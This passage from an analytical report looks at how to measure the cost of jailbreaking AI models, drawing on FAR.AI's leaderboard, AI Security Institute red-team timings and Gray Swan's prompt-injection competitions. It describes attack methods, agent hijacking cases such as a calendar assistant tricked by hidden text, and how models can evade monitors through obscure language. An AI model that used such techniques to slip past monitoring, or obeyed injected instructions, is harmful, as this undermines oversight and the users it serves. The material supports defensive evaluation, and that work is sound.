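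Officials have started work on security standards for data centres. In July 2026 the government published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which draws on experience with high-performance computing. The programme for a workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", the draft for level 5 and a government framework for data centres. A standard for level 3 could be especially useful because it would give auditors definite requirements to check a company against.

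### Strengths and weaknesses of the levels

With these levels, a company can state which attackers it expects to stop. A company that claims level 3, for example, expects to stop ten professionals with $1 million and several months, which the public couldn't learn from a claim of "robust" security. A regulator can then ask whether that is enough for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic.

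The boundaries between levels are approximate. The text of RAND's report counts eight methods of theft as feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, while its table of scores shows nine and its summary gives "about a dozen". The disagreement among the experts matters much more. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, where defenders have plenty of experience, but disagreed about levels 4 and 5, where most attacks remain secret. RAND's team thought it had probably underestimated the strongest attackers, since it could count only attacks that somebody had discovered or described.

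A level also describes protection against a single operation, but a laboratory may face many. RAND estimated that the leading states could each carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If a laboratory faced twenty independent operations of this class and had a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64 percent.

The levels also go out of date. RAND scored the methods as they stood in 2024 and marked several, including social engineering and password cracking, as likely to change very quickly. As AI tools strengthen attackers, a group with $10,000 may become able to do what once required a syndicate. A company that has not changed its defenses would then offer less protection than its level implies.

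The most serious weakness of RAND's levels is that anyone can claim one without passing a test. A chip maker, by contrast, needs a laboratory's results and a certification body's decision before it can advertise a Common Criteria rating. RAND did not intend its levels as a standard and set up no equivalent procedure.

RAND's definitions suggest how a developer might test its claim to a level. For level 3, it could put a dummy file the size of its weights behind the same defences, then pay ten outside professionals up to $1 million to steal it within six months. If they succeeded, the claim would be false. If they failed, it would be more credible, though hired testers cannot threaten the staff or their families as a criminal syndicate might. A similar test of level 4 would take 100 people a year and cost $10 million, much less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. A test of level 5 would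 take 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and up to $1 billion, and most people with those skills already work for governments. RAND accordingly defines level 5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

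## Automated tests that price an attack on an AI model

Suppose a tester asks two AI models for a defamatory article about a politician. One model writes it on the first attempt, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If the tester allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100 percent. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use an example like this to argue that testers should report what an attack costs as well as how often it works.

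Success rates can also make a large difference between models look smaller than it is. The start-up Gray Swan publishes a record of its tests on AI models, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attacks 94.3 percent of the time against the worst model and 2.3 percent against the best, a ratio of about 41. If each attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would need an average of about 6 attacks against the worst model and about 645 against the best, a ratio of more than 110.

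The cost per successful jailbreak, which is the cost of a try divided by its chance of success, avoids both problems. An attack that costs 2 cents a try and works 4 percent of the time costs 50 cents per success. One that costs $3 a try and works 90 percent of the time costs $3.33 per success, so the first attack is cheaper per success despite working much less often.

### Measuring attacks in computing

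Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, because the count does not depend on the processor. Running a language model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer. The count also includes the operations used by any second model that helps write the prompts and by a judge, a model that checks whether the answer is harmful.

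For each target, they allowed up to ten tries at every harmful request. They then plotted a risk–compute curve, which shows the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computing used so far. They summarized each curve mainly by the amount of computing at which half the requests had succeeded.

The study tested ten models whose weights are public, using three kinds of attack. A template attack puts the request into ready-made wording. A rewriting attack uses a second model to revise the prompt after each refusal. A gradient attack uses the target's weights to calculate a better prompt, and has to run the target more than a hundred times for each try. The table shows how many trillions of operations were needed to reach 50 percent success on seven of the models.

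| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 400 | 39 | 23 |

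Tulu 3 was hardest to break after the first stage of training, which taught it to imitate example answers. It lost some of this protection during later stages, which trained it on people's preferences between answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Within ten tries, the template attack succeeded on 50 percent of requests after the first stage, 67 percent after the second and 90 percent against the final version. Developers normally release the final version, so a safety test on an earlier one may overstate how safe the released model is.

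Training aimed specifically at safety had mixed results. A version of Qwen3 with this training took about 43 percent more computing to break with the rewriting attack and 16 percent more with the template attack. But the gradient attack succeeded on 67 percent of requests against this version, up from 36 percent against the original.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the largest took 20 times as much computing to break as the smallest under the gradient attack, but only 2.8 times as much under the template attack. Most of the twentyfold rise occurs because the largest model has 14 times as many weights, so each try takes roughly 14 times as much computing. The attacker needs only slightly more tries. The template attack uses less computing to begin with, and much of that goes to running the judge, which is the same size whatever the target.

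The European standard for safes counts only the lowest score, and the same rule suits AI models because an attacker can choose the method that takes the least computation. Breaking the largest Qwen2.5 model therefore takes at most 23 trillion operations, however well it resists the gradient attack. Testers who report a model's resistance to one computationally demanding attack may be measuring its resistance to a method no attacker will use.

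These attacks are also cheap. A gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor. If a processor rents for $1 an hour, the slowest run costs 5 cents a request. Raising that price 20-fold, to $1, would make little difference to anyone who wants the answer.

The summary figure averages the computing over all requests, including the half that failed, so the computing per success is about twice as high. "Not reached" means only that fewer than half the requests had succeeded within ten tries, and the rewriting attack had succeeded on 42 percent. The computing needed also differed up to about fivefold between kinds of harm within a single model, so the average may hide a kind of harm for which attacks succeed easily.

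### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

An outsider can add up the bill for using a model that runs on its developer's servers, but cannot count the operations inside it. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks four such models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They are Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

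FAR.AI assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from its toolkit of building blocks and tested them on every model. It drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500, choosing combinations that tend to work in practice.

The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that experts had reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three stages, separately for each model and area:

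- In stage 1, a candidate had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
- In stage 2, it had to work on at least 12 of 24 different requests.
- In stage 3, it had to work on at least 54 of all 72, which is the 75 percent bar for a universal jailbreak.

The first stage rejects few good candidates. A candidate that works on 75 percent of requests passes about 97 percent of the time, while one that works on 25 percent passes about 11 percent.

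*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for the other two models. The random candidates produced 63 of Grok's and 18 of Gemini's, and the rest came from the expert's candidates. Their success rate was about 12 times that of the random candidates against Grok and about 26 times against Gemini.

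### How the formula sets a price

FAR.AI's formula imagines an attacker who works through the candidates one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak. It multiplies three quantities:

price = cost of one attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

One attempt costs what the developer charges for processing the prompt and generating the answer. The number of candidates the attacker tries depends on how common universal jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker will need 50 tries on average to find one.

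The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be. FAR.AI assumes 103 attempts for a full test, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and one that works 75 percent. An attacker can save money by first trying each candidate 8 times and dropping those that work fewer than 4 times.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes the quick check. Each candidate gets 8 attempts in the quick check, and those that pass get 95 more, for an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate. The price is then $0.05 × 50 × 17.5, or about $44. Without the quick check, every candidate would get all 103 attempts, and the price would be $0.05 × 50 × 103, or about $258.

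FAR.AI also raises the price when the successful jailbreaks are similar, meaning they share many building blocks. If ten successes are one idea in ten wordings, the formula counts them as one and multiplies the price by ten. FAR.AI reasons that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than a model with one.

That is true, but the adjustment does not fit the attacker the formula describes. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries them in random order will need about 91 tries on average to find one, however similar the ten are. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one repair. It also matters to an attacker with a different toolkit, which might not include the one idea that works.

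### What the four models cost to break

According to the press release, a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The release gives only a minimum of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also applied its formula to each area separately, for an attacker who makes the quick check and for one who does not.

| Model | Headline price | By area, with the quick check | By area, without it |
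|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology. No candidate in the biology calculation was universal, so the formula gives both models the same minimum of $14,200. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), however, reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested.

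The two sets of prices also differ for cyberattacks. This is Grok's weakest area according to the launch statement, at $24. Under the formula, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four areas with a Grok price, at $206.

The headline prices probably come from a simpler calculation that FAR.AI also describes, which divides the total spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By that calculation, the random search would have cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, which is believable for two searches of the same size. An area with many near-identical successes gets a low price by this method but not by a formula that counts them as one, which could explain the difference for cyberattacks.

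Estimates of the cost of defeating Grok's safeguards therefore range from $24 to $954. The ranking of the models by cost is much more stable. When FAR.AI varied the size of the quick check, the 75 percent threshold and several other settings, Grok was always the cheapest to attack, followed by Gemini, and the other two cost far more.

### What the $14,200 floor means

When every candidate fails, the formula would give an infinite price, so FAR.AI sets a floor on the price using a standard statistical rule for searches that find nothing. Suppose 1,000 candidates have failed. If 3 in every 1,000 candidates worked, a search of this size would still find none about 5 percent of the time. FAR.AI can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. The floor is the cost of trying that many.

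The floor is a limit on what the search could detect, not an estimate of how strong either model is. A larger search that also found nothing would have given the same model a higher floor. The 95 percent confidence applies only to candidates from the same toolkit. Many of these candidates share building blocks and are likely to fail together, so 1,000 failures are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent failures would be.

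The floor is also hard to compare with the other prices because it seems to be calculated for an attacker who tests every candidate in full. The quick check should save an attacker a lot of money on a strong model, since almost every candidate would fail it and need no more attempts. But when FAR.AI varies the check from 0 to 30 attempts, the floor stays between $13,900 and $14,200, while the typical price for Grok moves between $122 and $925.

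If so, the floor should be compared with the prices in the last column of the table. It is 15 to 20 times Grok's price but only about 2 to 7 times Gemini's. Attacking the two strongest models could cost any amount above the floor, so the true gap may still exceed the hundredfold difference that FAR.AI announced, but these figures would not be enough to establish that.

### Successes that the judges missed

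FAR.AI used AI judges to decide whether each answer gave real help. To check the judges, its staff labelled 600 answers by hand. Where the staff and the judges disagreed, reviewers labelled the answer again without seeing either verdict. Measured against the final labels, the judges had wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. The true error rates could be somewhat higher, because nobody rechecked the answers on which the staff and the judges agreed.

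Because the test misses a quarter of successes, the 75 percent threshold is much stricter than it sounds. A jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and fail. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent on average.

The judges missed a third of the successes in biology, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67 percent if they missed its successes at the average rate. This may partly explain why the formula gives no price for biology on Grok or Gemini. But the sample contained only 60 biology successes, and the judges may miss fewer when a jailbreak produces long, detailed answers.

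The misses probably do not affect the order of Grok and Gemini, because the judges missed about as many successes for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for an earlier Grok model. The staff found no real successes for the Claude and GPT models in the sample, which were also earlier versions, so the check does not measure how often the judges would miss a success against those models. FAR.AI also did not test whether the answers were correct, so its prices are for answers that look useful, some of which might not work.

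### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI fixed the wording of every candidate before the test, including the follow-up message that some contained, so no attack changed in response to a refusal. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive for so many candidates and requests. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

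In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in the originally reported results. The researchers attacked each one with methods tuned to it, including automated search and human red-teaming, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite this result as a reason to measure the cost of an attack, since the earlier tests had used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence.

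Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, whereas commercial chatbots usually have several layers of protection, so the result does not show that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would fail in the same way. It does support NIST's warning that new defences often fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen, and FAR.AI's test cannot rule out that possibility. AI Frontiers' report of a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks suggests that the model has a weakness the toolkit did not find. Boundary point jailbreaking, an automated attack that the AI Security Institute published in 2026, has a different main drawback for attackers, which is the risk of detection, because its search triggers the developer's filters very many times.

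Attackers can adapt simply by continuing a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that continued over several messages to compare 15 models from five developers.

| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Not given | 88% |
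| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single figures | Nearly 25% |
| Claude models | Low single figures | 11% to 16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts, ranking below the Claude models, but had the best result of all 15 models against attacks that ran over a longer conversation. A buyer's ranking of the models would therefore have depended on which results they looked at. The order of models in FAR.AI's test might also change if its attackers could respond to refusals.

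Settings mattered almost as much as the choice of model. When Cisco turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, the success rate of the longer attacks fell by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI ran its models at high reasoning levels, except in the initial tests of the two strongest models, which used a medium level. Attacking Grok or Gemini may therefore cost less than FAR.AI estimated when a customer uses a faster setting.

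### The minimum standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known kinds of attack that any leading model should withstand. At least one major developer already has a defence against each of them. The defences include filters on prompts and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, detectors that look for warning signs inside the model, and training that makes the model put the developer's instructions before the user's.

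A model that fails the standard has a weakness that competitors have already dealt with, but passing shows only that a model resisted the attacks on the list. The standard thus resembles a basic grade for safes, except that safe testers tailor their attack to each safe, while FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 candidate attacks against every model. Using the same attacks makes the comparison fair but each test less demanding.

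FAR.AI concludes in the launch statement that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". The two models that held up are good evidence that the technology exists, but they do not show that the choice is easy. FAR.AI itself says that the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and the leaderboard does not measure how often they refuse harmless requests or how much they slow answers.

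Governments could still use a minimum standard, for example by refusing to buy models that fail it. They would have to keep the list of attacks up to date, because a model trained against published attacks can pass without being much safer against new ones.

### What a dollar figure measures

FAR.AI says its prices assume an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. They leave out the cost of building the toolkit and the wages of whoever runs it. This omission matters most for the expert's 500 candidates, which succeeded far more often but took an experienced person to design. Davies measures this kind of labor in *State of Jailbreaks* by counting the hours experts need.

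The price can change for reasons unrelated to safeguards. If a developer halved what it charges for each attempt, the price of a jailbreak would halve too, even though the model would be just as likely to comply. A model that writes longer answers would look more secure because every attempt would cost more. The formula also omits account bans, which could make a long search cost much more than the prompts alone.

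The price of finding a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm it could do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The system covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks and scores each from 0 to 3 on four questions, including how easy it is to discover. The most important question is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere. A $24 jailbreak that gives an attacker only what criminals already sell, or what another model would provide if asked, would score 0 on that question.

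Results for particular models also go out of date within months. Based on its own tests and outside tests it arranged, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan has tested later models, but it reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds rather than the cost of an attack. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026.

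Converting those rates into costs requires assumptions that Gray Swan does not make. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 13 percent of the time against the OpenAI model and 44 percent of the time against Google's. But iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so the real figures may be higher. These figures also apply only to single requests, where success is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

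FAR.AI's dollar figures are therefore most useful for ranking models under one toolkit. A company choosing between the four models in July 2026 had good reason to think Grok 4.5 was the easiest to misuse. But a government could not rely on the number to decide whether $14,200 is enough to keep terrorists out. Even if it were a true price, it would be less than 50% above the $10,000 budget of RAND's second class of attacker, and a criminal syndicate with $1 million could pay it seventy times.

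## How long human experts take to break AI safeguards

FAR.AI fixed its candidate jailbreaks in advance, but a person whose request is refused can work out why and try something else. The AI Security Institute has a team that attacks models in this way and records how long each one takes to break. The team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

### Two models, six months apart

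In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Testers tried to get answers to biological requests that the developers had trained the models to refuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks made the models comply about equally often, but compliance rates do not show whether a beginner could have used the answers.

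UKTN (2025) reported this as a roughly 40-fold improvement in the institute's tests. But the institute did not name the models, so readers cannot tell whether the same company made both. Davies, who leads the team, gave two more comparisons in his talk that show why this matters.

| Comparison | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
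| Recent models from two developers, biology | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biology | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The time experts needed to break safeguards differed tenfold between recent models from different developers, so part of the 40-fold difference may come from who built the two models rather than from six months of progress.

Luck may also explain some of the difference, because each time appears to come from a single search. If testers were equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long they had been trying, a 7-hour search would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours. A 10-minute search would be compatible with an average of 3 minutes to more than 6 hours, so the two ranges overlap. Real searches probably depend less on luck than this, and the need for a new attack is separate evidence that the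 second model was harder to break.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a method somebody else had discovered, while the 7 hours included discovering a new jailbreak. ENISA's rules for smart cards score discovering an attack separately from repeating it for this reason. If the testers had published their jailbreak, others might have been able to repeat it in minutes, until the developer blocked it.

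### Effort rather than intelligence

Davies credited the improvement to developers' investment in particular defences, such as separate filters and extra training. He said some people had expected smarter models to recognise attacks and refuse to help, but he had not seen evidence that this was the main reason.

The last row of the table is good evidence for his view. The model's general intelligence was the same in every subject, but it took about thirty times as long to break in biology, where its developer had concentrated its defences. The institute adds that some subjects are easier to protect because they have fewer harmless uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying customers. Spending may therefore buy more protection in biology than in other subjects. Davies did not say how much developers had spent, so nobody can calculate from his figures how many hours of resistance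 they got per dollar.

A model's greater intelligence can even help the attacker. The institute points out that an attacker and a capable model may be able to converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. This is a practical example of the gap between filter and model that Ball and colleagues studied.

The institute has seen less progress in protecting models whose weights anyone can download, since users can strip the safeguards from their own copies.

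### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest so far. According to The Decoder, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

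Six hours for cyberattacks may be progress even though the previous year's test took seven, because that test concerned biology. Davies's team had needed only about 10 minutes to break one well-protected model's safeguards against harmful requests outside biology. If the safeguards against cyberattacks were as easy to break then, six hours would be a large improvement.

A New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 also reports that breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, a figure that probably comes from the same test. Its reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. When the chatbot refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. Such an attack therefore takes money for the prompts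 as well as the experts' time.

None of the headlines on the AI Security Institute's list of red-team research up to 23 November 2026 gives a newer figure in hours. The most informative later result is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had four private firms try to jailbreak Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI also checked how much it impaired the model's abilities. OpenAI's account of the firms' work gives neither the number of people involved nor the time they spent, so it is hard to tell how thorough the search was.

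OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company added defences against them. Its searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to new training methods, which fits Davies's account. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, though, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacking programs generated to defeat earlier models.

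### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

A small team of specialists can show that a jailbreak exists, but not how many other people could find one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 to test this. The AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

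The competitors attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. In 44 simulated settings, each model worked as an agent, a system that can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. In one setting, competitors had to make a model acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records. In another, they had to make a calendar assistant delete all its user's appointments by hiding text in a list of local events.

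Competitors made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in 29. Gray Swan calculated success rates by session, which could include several attempts, and the average was 12.7 percent. The rate was 5.7 percent when competitors typed their attacks directly and 27.1 percent when they hid instructions in material the agent would read.

Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest success rates, but the rates are an imperfect ranking of the models. OpenAI's o3, for example, joined late in the competition, which may have made it look weaker than it was. Some of the successful attacks were also doubtful. One competitor had to make an agent break a rule against writing French, and passed the automatic check by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times.

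Gray Swan then reused 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. A single attempt made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 percent of the settings. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed in nearly all settings. Attacks that worked on the strongest models tended to work on weaker ones too. Running the models for the transfer experiments cost roughly $1,000, far less than the labour of finding the attacks.

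The institute also used the competition to compare models' robustness with their general ability, measured by scores on a set of difficult science questions. Ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but differed considerably in robustness. With about twenty models, a relationship this weak could be due to chance, but the true relationship could also be much stronger. The results are better evidence that a capable model can be easy to attack than that capability makes no difference to robustness.

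*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper by researchers from Gray Swan, Meta and elsewhere, describes a later competition in which every attack used hidden instructions. The 464 competitors made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. This rate is close to the earlier one, but the tasks and competitors were different, so the similarity does not show that the models had stopped improving. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model, whose weights are public, but on none of the closed models. Attackers who practise on a weak model may therefore still need to develop different attacks for a strong one.

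### What prizes reveal

Prize money in the 2025 competition averaged about $2.77 per success, or $86 per competitor. If the average competitor spent ten hours on it, they earned less than $9 an hour. Many people presumably took part for practice, reputation or fun, so the prize money understates the value of their labour.

A bounty for a single jailbreak is harder to interpret when nobody wins it, because it then shows at most that breaking the model would have taken more effort than the prize was worth to the people who tried. Bramah's 200-guinea prize for picking his lock went unclaimed for decades, but hardly anyone is known to have tried.

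An unclaimed bounty may be weaker evidence of security than its size suggests, even if it attracts serious competitors. Suppose a developer offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak, and ten equally skilled people value their time at $100 an hour. Each has a one in ten chance of being first, so the prize is worth $2,000 to each of them and justifies 20 hours of work. If they all give up after 20 hours, they have searched for 200 hours in total without success. Under the rule that FAR.AI used for its price floor, this gives 95 percent confidence only that a search takes at least 67 hours on average, at a cost of $6,700, or about a third of the prize.

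A claimed bounty is more informative than an unclaimed one because it proves that somebody could find a jailbreak. But it does not show what the search cost, since the winner may have been lucky or have cared more about publicity than money. Someone who could sell a jailbreak to criminals for more than the bounty has a reason not to claim it.

OpenAI opened a public bounty for universal jailbreaks when it released GPT-5.5, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Prize money alone is a poor way to compare bounties from different developers, because a larger prize may be for a harder task. One bounty might require a single prompt that gets the model to answer ten questions about biology, while another accepts different prompts for five questions about hacking. The rules on who may enter and whether the developer bans entrants' accounts also affect how hard the prize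 is to win.

A public challenge can make safeguards look unbroken if it ends a few days too soon. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters resisted a public challenge for several days in February 2025, but that after five days four people had passed all eight levels.

The article also describes a 2024 Gray Swan contest in which competitors broke 23 of 25 models. The two they did not break were Gray Swan's own prototypes, and a co-founder of the company co-wrote the article. The organisers hid the models' identities, which reduces the risk of bias, but an independent contest would be more convincing.

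### How far to trust the hours

Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". His testers are specialists who look for jailbreaks full time, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. But a handful of specialists cannot know every method, so someone outside the team may be faster.

Developers often give testers help that an attacker would not get. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policies and versions of the model with some protections removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off some safeguards so that they could attack others separately. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also gave British and American government researchers access to its models and filters. An outsider would probably take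 longer and might lose several accounts. The institute did not say what help its testers had with the two anonymous models, so different test conditions could explain some of the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours.

The testers also timed only the search for the first universal jailbreak. This doesn't show how long it would take to find another once the developer blocks the first, which might be another 7 hours or another 700. The institute could find out by timing a second search after the repair. If the model has many weaknesses, as in Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs, the second search should take about as long as the first. A much longer second search would suggest that the repair had removed a whole class of attacks.

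Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. A model that the team now breaks in 7 hours might have taken them much longer with their methods from two years earlier, so comparisons over time may understate how much the safeguards have improved.

### Expert hours and automated prices

Measured by either expert hours or FAR.AI's prices, some leading models are much harder to break than others, and the weakest can be broken with methods already in circulation. The two measures differ on how much the strongest models cost to break. At $200 an hour, the six hours that the institute needed for GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. FAR.AI's minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200, which six hours of work would cost only if the expert charged almost $2,400 an hour.

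Some of the gap may be real progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol is the later model. But the two methods also count different things. FAR.AI counts the price of prompts and leaves out wages, while the institute counts expert time and leaves out computing. An estimate of the full cost would be

cost = hours × hourly wage + prompts × price per prompt.

An attack that took 7 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour and 5,000 automated prompts at 5 cents each would cost $1,650. Testers could report the labor and prompt costs separately, which would also show whether better tools were reducing the need for skilled people.

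Developers spend far more than this looking for weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If an hour costs $1, that is more than $700,000. This is not the price of one jailbreak, because OpenAI was trying to find and block as many as it could, while an attacker needs only one that it missed.

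## What defences cost in capability, computing and refused requests

OpenAI finished its 700,000 hours of automated searching before it released GPT-5.6, but safeguards use computing power every time a customer uses a model. They also block some harmless requests, and certain defences make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Researchers first measured this drop in performance in image-recognition programs.

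### Accuracy lost in image classifiers

The usual way to harden an image classifier is adversarial training. The developer alters each training picture, within a fixed limit, to confuse the classifier as much as possible, and trains it to give the right answer anyway. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared classifiers trained with and without this method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier trained without it correctly labelled 92.2 percent of unaltered pictures.

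| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale of 255 | Hardened classifier, unaltered pictures | Ordinary classifier, under attack | Hardened classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

Against the largest changes, the developer gives up 12.6 points of ordinary accuracy to gain about 42 points under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss with an invented task in which a classifier chooses between two labels. It sees one strong clue, which is right 95 percent of the time, and many weak clues, each only slightly better than a coin toss. Pooling the weak clues gives the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But a small change is enough to reverse each weak clue, and an attacker who reverses all of them makes the pooled answer wrong more than 99 percent of the time. The same change is too small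 to reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that relies on that clue alone is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

They also proved that, on this task, a classifier that is wrong on a share δ of ordinary cases can be right on at most 19δ of cases under attack. A classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19 percent under attack, and one with 96 percent can reach at most 76 percent. More training data does not raise this limit, because the conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack is part of the task.

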